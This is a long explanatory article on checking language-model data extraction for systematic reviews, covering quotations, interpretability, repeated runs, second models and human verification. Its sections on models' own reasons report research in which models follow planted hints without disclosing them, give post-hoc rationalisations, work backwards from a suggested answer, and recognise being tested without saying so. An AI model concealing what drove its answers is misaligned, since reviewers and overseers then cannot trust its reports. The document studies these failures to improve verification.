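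A supporting quotation doesn't establish that the model got the number from the quoted sentence. If the extraction form puts the value before the quotation, the model had already written the number when it began to quote. It may have used the sentence, or it may have taken the number from the abstract or from an earlier report of the trial in its training data and then found a sentence that fits. Asking for the quotation first helps a little, because the model then predicts the number from text that includes the quotation. But it can still ignore the quotation, as the small models in *Cited but Unused* did with the passages they cited. The researchers could detect this only because they had changed the passages. When the model's memory matches the paper, as it normally does for a published trial, the output looks the same whichever one the model used.

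Changing the value in a copy of the paper can show whether the model relied on memory. A similar test can help explain why it chose a particular column. Suppose the model returns 14 from the first of two columns, and the second contains 41. The reviewer can swap the columns, headings included. A model that reads the headings will still return 14, while one that takes the first number will return 41. This takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of the network, but it tests only the explanations the reviewer has thought of.

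A quotation also can't support an answer of "not reported", because there is no sentence to quote. Someone has to search the paper to check it.

### The model's own reasons

If asked why it chose 14, the model might reply that the review defines the outcome at 30 days. This is plausible, but a model can give a standard explanation for something it did another way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

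Reasoning written before the answer is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model predicts the answer partly from that reasoning. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. To test whether it is faithful, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The reasoning is unfaithful if it argues for B on scientific grounds without mentioning the hint.

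Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used cues such as an expert's suggested answer, or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models followed the cues but did not mention them in their reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail does not make an account more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

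Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions, and got much more varied results. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Chen's low figures therefore don't hold for every model. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though, because they depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For one kind of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

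### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

Reviewers often keep only a model's final answer, which usually contains less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had been given a hint pointing to a wrong option and had chosen that option. It searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time.

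| Hint | Answers that followed it | Mentioned only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer to the same question | 652 | 72.2% |
| Improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about the scoring | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| A data tag that gives the answer | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern that marks the answer | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

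DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful reasoning in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. A team that saves the table and discards the reasoning would lose nearly all of this information.

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing simply because answers are much shorter than reasoning, and a model that has to give a final answer will leave out most of its working. Searching for words is also a crude method, because search terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily turn up in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to a hint. Some models may also have chosen the wrong option on their own, in which case they had no influence to report.

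All these tests used exam questions with misleading hints rather than data extraction from papers, but similar cues occur in reviews. Suppose a model reads the invented trial and returns 41. The reviewer runs it again with a colleague's draft table pasted in, which contains 14. The model returns 14 and gives the reason that the review defines the outcome at 30 days. Both the answer and the reason are correct, but the colleague's table caused the change. On the next paper, without a draft to copy, the model may again take its value from the one-year column. A team that uses a model to check human extraction should therefore have it extract each value before it is given the human one.

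Models also reason badly when no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected cases in which models took plainly illogical steps that they did not disclose. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own reasoning on 69 questions in a separate chat, it flagged all 13 where people had confirmed such a step, but also 40 others. Asking a model to check its reasoning can find bad steps, but a person still has to sort them from the many false alarms.

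Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a number from a table is easy for models like these, so they may write little about how they did it.

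A model's stated reasons are still worth reading because they can expose a mistake. If the reasoning for a value refers to deaths within a year when the reviewer wanted a different time point, the reviewer knows something went wrong. But sensible reasoning is weak evidence that the model will choose correctly in the next paper.

Calculated items are an exception. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. If a paper reports that 11.7% of 120 patients died, the model can write 0.117 × 120 and software can do the arithmetic. The formula is a faithful explanation of the result because it produced the result. It doesn't explain why the model picked 11.7% and 120, but a reviewer can check both against the paper.

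### Tracing the computation

Researchers can look inside the network instead of relying on the model's explanation of its own answer. This is difficult because a model performs billions of computations for every word, and a single artificial neuron typically takes part in many unrelated tasks.

To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for parts of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For a given prompt, software drew a graph of which features activated which others in producing the next token. The researchers removed the minor connections, then grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand.

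The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers change the corresponding activity in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

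The most relevant finding for reviewers concerns invented answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default in any conversation with a user. When a question concerns a familiar name, features for known names suppress these default features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names in the Batkin question, the model named a sport, in some cases chess.

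The model can also answer wrongly when researchers do not interfere with it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous paper that he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised him, although it could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

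The mechanism may pose a risk for data extraction. A well-known trial might activate the same features, and the model might then supply an outcome that the paper never reported, even if it would write "not reported" for an obscure trial. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. Their explanation is incomplete even for names. They had to change the features' activity by unusually large amounts to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan.

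The method can also reveal unfaithful reasoning. In one test, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply the result by 5. In the prompt, a user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine it gave changed to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and ignored the suggestion. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to try to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically.

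### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A scientific paper has thousands of words, but Anthropic reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

The question about 14 and 41 raises a more specific problem. A language model has components called attention layers, which move information from one place in the text to another. When a model copies a number out of a table, these layers presumably play a large part in picking the right cell. Lindsey and colleagues' method takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. In the cosine example, the graph showed that the model had used the suggested answer but not why it had attended to the suggestion.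 A graph for the invented trial might likewise show that the 14 in the table led to the 14 in the answer, which the reviewer already suspected. The method also has trouble explaining why something didn't happen, such as why the model didn't answer 41.

Medical judgements are even harder to explain. In one example, the model had to choose a single question to ask a man with fatigue and swollen ankles. It asked about chest pain, which is a good question because the answer helps to distinguish two heart conditions. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions or had chosen the question by some cruder method.

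Research in 2026 has made it easier to read a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe internal activity in ordinary words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a reviewer would need other evidence to confirm that a plausible description is accurate.

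*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never reach its output. These concepts account for only a small part of the model's processing, most of which is automatic. Copying a number may well be automatic, in which case this technique would reveal little about it.

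*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, reports that neurons are easier to describe and predict than most researchers had assumed, which could make substitutes with millions of features less necessary. Describing each neuron would still fall far short of explaining a single answer about a long paper.

Two leading research teams have turned away from the goal of a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. His main reason is that safety work needs usable tools soon, so the shift isn't evidence that a full explanation is impossible. But reviewers can't count on having one in the next few years.

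These techniques also need access to the network's internal activity. A team that uses a commercial model over the internet sees only the model's output, so it cannot apply them.

### Models that change and answers that vary

A team that can't explain a model's answer may still want to reproduce it. This is difficult with commercial models because they run on the company's computers. Zabaleta and Lin point out that the company may change the model, its safety filters or the way it runs, and that researchers can't fully observe these changes. The same prompt may return 14 in March and 41 in September, and the team may have no way to find out why. For this reason, Zabaleta and Lin tested only open-weight models, which a team can archive with its prompts and outputs.

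Answers also vary between runs of the same model, partly because of the randomness that the temperature setting controls. This makes answers harder to reproduce and their causes harder to establish. Suppose a model returns 14 in 70% of runs and 41 in the rest, whatever else is in the prompt. To test whether a colleague's draft table affects the answer, a reviewer runs the prompt once without the table and once with it. In 21% of such tests (0.3 × 0.7), the answer will change from 41 to 14 even though the table has no effect. Young reduced this problem by setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the starting point of the random choices. A team without those settings has to run each version of the prompt several times.

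An archived model that gives the same answer every time can be just as hard to explain as one that doesn't. But if someone finds an error a year later, the team can still experiment on the model that made it.

### Whether a review needs an explanation

Systematic reviews have authority largely because readers can see how the authors reached their conclusions. On one view, a step that nobody can explain is therefore a defect, even if its results are good. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue along these lines in *Leveraging Generative AI for Clinical Evidence Synthesis Needs to Ensure Trustworthiness*, writing that it is hard to understand how a model produced a given summary from its input and that developers should build transparency in from the start. The opposing view is that a review needs accurate data and a record of where it came from, and that human reviewers can't fully explain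 their judgements either.

Interviews with people who do this work give some support to the second view. In spring 2023, Yun, Marshall and colleagues showed 16 experts summaries that models had written from memory (*Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, 2023). The experts' main objection was that the summaries were hard to verify, and their concerns included unknown provenance. The main things that would have reassured them were references, better guidance for the models, efficient ways to verify the output, and checking by subject experts. An account of the model's inner workings was not among them. However, the sample was small, and the experts naturally asked for sources first because the summaries had none.

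For a copied number, the second view is right. Anyone with the paper can check whether it reports 14 deaths within 30 days. If it does, the model's answer of 14 is correct, even if the model reached it by an absurd route. Similarly, a human extractor who can point to the table cell has given colleagues everything they need, and doesn't have to explain how they read the digits. People produced the adverse-event data that Xu and colleagues could not trace to any source, and the problem was the missing provenance.

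Even here, the argument doesn't cover blank fields, which have no provenance, and it assumes that someone checks the number. If a team checks 50 values and accepts the other 950 because of the tool's measured accuracy, it is relying on the tool to work the same way on papers that nobody has checked. A tool that had partly memorized the famous trials in its test would do worse on new ones. Knowing the cause of its answers would reveal this, but so would testing it on recent papers, which is much easier.

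Provenance can't settle a risk-of-bias judgement, which is part of assessing a study's quality, because the paper contains the facts but not the rating. Suppose 8 people left the drug group of the invented trial early and 31 left the placebo group. The model could quote both numbers correctly and rate the risk as low, while another reviewer could quote them and rate it as high. The right rating depends on why people left and whether their leaving was related to their health. Measured accuracy is also less useful for these judgements, because the reference standard is a set of human judgements. The two scientists in Romanov and colleagues' study disagreed on about a fifth of their answers about reporting criteria, which are simpler than most questions about bias.

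The first view is stronger here, but readers mainly need a justification they can examine. If the model's justification is that nearly all of the 31 left because they moved away, and the paper confirms it, the low rating is defensible, whatever happened inside the network. Readers assess a human reviewer's rating the same way. Anthropic makes this comparison too, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A rule that excluded every judgement without a full causal explanation would also exclude human judgements.

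A model can give a good justification for a rating even when something irrelevant influenced it. Suppose it rates trials from famous journals more leniently. Nearly every trial has something to praise and something to criticise, so the model could write a reasonable paragraph for each rating, and nobody who read them one at a time would notice the pattern. The hint experiments make this a realistic worry. The team can run a similar test by removing the journal and authors' names from a set of papers, running the model again several times, and seeing whether the ratings change. This would reveal the influence without any tracing.

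Human reviewers may also favour famous journals, so comparing them with models is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker on consistency and responsibility. When researchers on Zabaleta and Lin's team repeated 250 of their own screening decisions after 8 to 12 weeks, 99.6% were the same, although screening is easier than judging bias. A hosted model may have changed in that time. A human reviewer also has to defend a rating to colleagues and can be held to it later, whereas the experts that Yun and colleagues interviewed worried that nobody would be clearly accountable for a model's harmful output. A popular model that favours famous journals could also affect hundreds of reviews in the same direction, while a person with that preference affects only the reviews they work on.

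## Checking answers with quotations, repeated runs and second models

A reviewer can find out that a value is wrong without knowing why the model returned it. Software can run a series of checks on every value, and a person then reviews those that fail. The checks take little effort, but each misses some kinds of error.

The table lists the checks in the order a team would apply them. The examples come from the invented heart failure trial, where the review needs the six-month count of 12 admissions on the drug, not the twelve-month count of 34.

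| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an exact quotation and its location | A value with nothing in the paper to quote | "Not reported" when the paper does report the count |
| Search the paper for the quotation | An invented sentence that gives 9 admissions | A real sentence about twelve months, quoted for the six-month field |
| Test whether the quotation supports the value | The twelve-month sentence, if it names the time point | A table cell whose time point is in a heading that the quotation leaves out |
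| Run the same model again | 12 in three runs and 34 in two | 34 in every run |
| Ask a different model | 12 from one model and 34 from the other | 34 from both, or a blank from both |
| Send disagreements to a person | Errors among the flagged values | Errors in values on which the models agreed |

### Finding the quotation in the paper

Romanov and colleagues asked for a quotation with every value in their calcium-binding test so that they could quickly check the value against the paper. Software can search the paper for the quotation, which works well against fabrication because an invented value has no real sentence to support it. However, the quotation may not explain how the model got the value.

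An exact search can reject good quotations when PDF conversion has split a word or changed a symbol, so some systems accept near matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes one such system, which assesses whether a paper's ideas are new. It scores a quotation by doubling the number of matching tokens and dividing by the total number of tokens in both texts, and it accepts scores above 0.6.

Accepting near matches is risky when a quotation contains numbers. Suppose the paper reads "12 of 120 patients on the drug went into hospital within six months", and the model quotes the sentence with 9 in place of 12. If each word or number counts as one token, 12 of the 13 tokens match, so the score is 24/26, or 0.92, and the altered quotation passes easily. A team can prevent this by requiring the digits to match exactly.

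Another solution is to replace the model's quotation with the paper's original text. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts facts from papers on neutron experiments. The tool locates the quoted passage and stores the paper's own words with their position, so a reviewer never sees a version that the model has altered.

Text matching also works on a very large scale. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations that a model had supplied for facts about plants and animals, and found 90.1% of them word for word. Wang stresses that a match doesn't establish that the quotation supports the value or that the value is correct. In a sample of 100 records, the quotation supported the value every time, but the sources were short descriptions written by another model, which are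 much easier to work with than scientific papers and their crowded tables.

### A real quotation beside a wrong value

Two members of Jacobson's team reviewed 334 facts that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had extracted for their tool. Of the 268 that the tool had marked as supported, 186 (69%) were correct and had a sound quotation. Another 27 had the right value but a faulty quotation, for example one assembled from separate fragments. In the other 55 (21%), the value was in the wrong field, too vague or unsupported by the quotation. The team reviewed facts with suspicious quotations first, so the error rates for the whole set are probably lower.

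The researchers then rewrote the prompt to require a short, exact quotation for every fact and to record which material each value belonged to. In a new random sample of 59 facts, 56 (95%) were correct with a sound quotation, though the two samples aren't directly comparable. Both wrong entries were in the wrong field. For example, a strain applied to a sample was recorded as the sample's form. A text search can't catch this kind of error, because the words are in the paper.

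A model can check whether a quotation supports a value, but it may not do so reliably. When Jacobson and colleagues used the same model for extraction and for this check, it flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags were mistaken.

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, use a more careful procedure to check the 133 items their system extracts from each prostate cancer trial. A verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the extracted value. If a model is given the answer 34 first, it can easily approve it because 34 appears on the page, without considering the time point.

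The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, yet the finished table was only 91.7% accurate. Part of the gap comes from fields wrongly left blank, which contain no value to verify. The verifier also made mistakes. In a version of the system that deleted any value the verifier rejected, 53% of the deleted values were correct. The final version keeps rejected values and marks them for review.

Quotations do little to catch omissions, so when the model leaves a field blank, EviSearch requires it to list the pages it read and what they report. This gives a reviewer a place to start looking for the missing value.

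### Running the same model again

In a fresh run, the model cannot see its first answer, unlike when it is asked to correct itself, which had mixed results in the sepsis test. When Romanov and colleagues ran seven models five times on the calcium papers, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 19.2% changed between right and wrong, and 4.4% were wrong every time. The models got about 11% of the items wrong in an average run, so repetition could not expose roughly 40% of the errors in a run.

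Romanov and colleagues recommend running a model at least five times and taking the majority answer. This helps some models much more than others. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% across its five runs, but its majority answers were 89.0% correct. GPT-5.5 gained one percentage point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a fraction of a point. A single run can also be misleading, since Kimi scored 95.2% in one run and no more than 80.2% in the other four.

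Repeated runs may be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing an answer by majority. In the experiment on lab-grown brain tissue (organoids), the models gave yes-or-no answers about whether papers met reporting criteria. When a model gave the same answer in all five runs, that answer matched the two scientists' shared judgement in 93.2% of cases. If one run differed, the majority answer matched in only 65.0% of cases, and with a 3–2 split in 55.2%, little better than a coin toss. Even one differing answer is therefore a good reason to have a person check the item. These figures exclude the fifth of assessments on which the scientists disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

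Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct on some other tasks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered hard science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of these tests, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. A team therefore can't assume that unanimous answers are 93% reliable without testing this on its own fields. The 48% isn't an estimate for data extraction, though, because copying a number is far easier than answering these questions and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

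Ding also found that the consistency came partly from the position of the answer options. A model that always takes the first column of a table would also be consistent because of position.

Repeated runs can also identify fields that are hard to extract. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, the UK Health Security Agency extracted each field ten times, with the temperature set almost to zero. On average, the most common output appeared in 9.4 of the ten runs for study design but only 5.5 for outcomes. Only 4% of outcome extractions were free of errors, compared with 71% for study design. Some of the variation was only in wording, so software should compare the extracted values, not their wording.

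### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the same errors as the first. In the organoid experiment, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched the scientists' answer in 89.2% of cases, compared with 92.1% for three different models and 93.3% for five. Replacing five runs of one model with one run each of five models therefore removed more than a third of the mismatches.

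Ahuja and colleagues build on an earlier experiment, with models from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus took the place of the two human extractors. The models agreed on 342 of 391 answers about prostate cancer trials, and about 94% of the agreed answers were right. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Each model then reconsidered its answer after receiving the other's. This resolved about half of the disagreements, but only 76% of the newly agreed answers were right. These items may have been harder, or one model may have adopted the other's wrong answer. A team should therefore record whether two models agreed before or after they exchanged answers.

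Low agreement can also reveal problems with a data field or with the reference standard. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 536 papers. When extracting the detailed disciplines of a paper's authors, the models agreed with each other only 49.4% of the time and with the human data even less. The researchers suggest that low agreement may signal hallucination, though this field may just be ambiguous.

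On whether a paper reused an existing simulation, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other 87.1% of the time, but with the human data only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time, respectively. The human answers may be wrong in some of these cases, as they were in the calcium data when nearly all the models contradicted them. But the two models come from the same company and could also share a misreading. The researchers describe agreement between models as a proposed diagnostic. They ran each model only once, so some of the disagreement may be variation between runs.

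Adding models to a vote doesn't always help, because several weaker models can outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

### How often two models share an error

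The value of a second model depends on how often both are wrong about the same item. Suppose each model is wrong with probability p. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability p². The correlation r measures how far the true figure exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess, p − p², which is the same as p(1 − p):

r = (P(both wrong) − p²) / p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

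P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each model gets 10% of items wrong, p² is 1% and p(1 − p) is 9%. Both models are wrong on 1% of items when r = 0, on 5.5% when r = 0.5, and on 10% when r = 1, because they then always fail on the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general version for models with different error rates. They had 15 open-weight models judge claims as true or false, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 for written answers. Two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always agree, but in data extraction an error stays hidden only if both models return the same wrong value. If one wrongly returns 34 and the other wrongly returns 9, the disagreement still exposes the problem.

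Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, their answers matched about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. The table combines this 60% with an error rate of 10% for each model.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
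|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

The last column is calculated from the others. With a correlation of 0.5, both models are right on 85.5% of items and give the same wrong answer on 3.3%, so they agree on 88.8%. Accepting only agreed answers would cut the error rate from 10% to 3.7% (3.3 divided by 88.8), which is still five times the rate for independent errors.

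It is unknown how often two models give the same wrong answer when both make an error in data extraction. Matching errors should be rarer than on a multiple-choice test because a wrong number could be almost anything, but often only one wrong number is plausible, such as the twelve-month count. When both models omit a value, their answers always match because both are blank. Comparing models is therefore least effective at catching omissions, which quotations also miss.

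Teams often choose a second model from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helps less than expected. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly with another method of reading the activity.

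The formula helps explain this. If both models have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, halving the correlation lowers the share of items both get wrong from 5.5% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 2.6%. An accurate second model is therefore usually a better choice than a weak one that makes different errors. But the benefit may be smaller than the formula suggests, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies.

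Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without a reference standard. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "more people on the drug than on placebo went into hospital" and "fewer people on the drug than on placebo went into hospital". A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. The check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't detect an error when both models have swapped the drug and placebo groups, because each will consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

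### Models as judges of other models

Many tests use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues studied judge models that used their own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A team that chooses an extraction tool this way may pick the one most like the judge.

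A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests when the judges tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a labelling task and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula estimates the number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges. For these models, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

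These results matter less when the judge has a reference standard. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to score their system, but gave it the clinicians' answer to each item, so it only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. A judge without the right answer has to extract it from the paper and can make extraction errors of its own.

### Sending disagreements to a person

In EviSearch, two agents extract every item separately. One reads the whole paper, including images of the pages, and the other searches the text for relevant pages. Both use the same model, so the system relies on their different access to the paper to make their errors differ. It sends an item to a person if the agents disagree or if a verifier can't reproduce the value.

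| Items a person reviews | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| A random 15.6% | 93.0% |
| The 15.6% that the system flagged | 95.2% |
| The flagged items and those both agents left blank (63.4%) | 98.0% |

About 27% of the flagged items were wrong, and they contained about 40% of all the errors, so reviewing them is much better than checking items at random. But this comparison slightly overstates the full system's advantage, because the agent that searches the text was slightly more accurate alone (92.3%) than the full system. Reviewing a random 15.6% of that agent's items would have raised its accuracy to 93.5%.

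The accuracy figures also assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the items they check. All the papers were about one disease, and a model did the scoring. Still, the results give a rough idea of where errors remain after automatic checks. About a third of the lost accuracy came from fields that both agents left blank, and about a quarter came from values that passed every check.

Checking every blank field would have quadrupled the reviewer's work. A team can reduce the work by checking only the blanks that matter most, such as missing event counts for the review's main outcome.

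## Human verification of extracted data

Automatic checks miss some errors, so a person still has to compare a model's output with the papers. How many errors they catch depends partly on whether they see the model's answer first. In the invented heart failure trial, a reviewer who has already found 12 admissions in the six-month column will object when the model returns 34, but one who sees the 34 first has to notice that it is wrong.

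| Division of the work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A model extracts and a person verifies | It saves the most time | The person may accept a wrong value or overlook a missing one |
| A person and a model extract independently, and a person settles the differences | The model's answers can't influence the first person's | It saves only the second person's extraction |
| A person extracts and a model checks | A team can add it to its usual method at little cost | The model may miss mistakes or suggest false corrections |

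### Claude and a verifier in six reviews

Gartlehner and colleagues tested the first arrangement in six ongoing systematic reviews of treatments. For 63 studies, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while a separate group extracted the same 9,341 items without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each answer then judged the differences.

| | Claude and a verifier | People only |
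|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The verified tables had about three fewer errors per study, but the rates of major errors were too close to tell which was lower. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, a research institute, funded the work.

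The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model "can improve accuracy". The journal version says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which the data support better. The confidence interval for the 91.0% figure, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about as narrow as it would be if all 9,341 items were independent. But the items came from 63 papers, and one misread table can cause many errors, so the real uncertainty is larger. Marking the answers also required judgement. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so the adjudicators must have accepted both answers for at least 2.8% of items.

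The 9.0% error rate comes from comparing finished tables, after verifiers had checked Claude's work, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's errors they caught. The rate would be the same if Claude alone had got 20% of the items wrong and the verifiers had removed more than half of its errors, or if it had got 10% wrong and they had removed only a tenth. In the second case, the team could have saved most of the time spent on verification. The result is also weak evidence about newer models, since the Claude versions were 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet.

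Counting corrections doesn't show how many errors the checkers missed. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for reviews, people who checked the output against the sources corrected three field values, but the output could have contained many more errors. To find out what verification adds, researchers have to score the model's output before and after it. Slides published by the US National Academies outline a study that could provide similar evidence. It would compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated versions of tasks that include data extraction, in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Another planned study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human verifier with people working alone.

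### A model as the second extractor

Cochrane calls for two people to extract outcome data independently, and checking a model's table does not count as independent extraction. IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy, makes the same point in its *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026). Replacing only one of the two people with a model keeps more of this safeguard. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* proposes that one person and one tool extract the data separately, then a second person compares the two tables and settles the differences.

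A model doesn't have to be as accurate as a person to be useful as a second rater. If the model returns 34 and the person recorded 12, someone rechecks the paper, which takes a few minutes. The same happens when the model invents a value for a field that the person left blank. Comparing their answers won't reveal an error that both make. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false, with false answers more common when a paper did not report the item.

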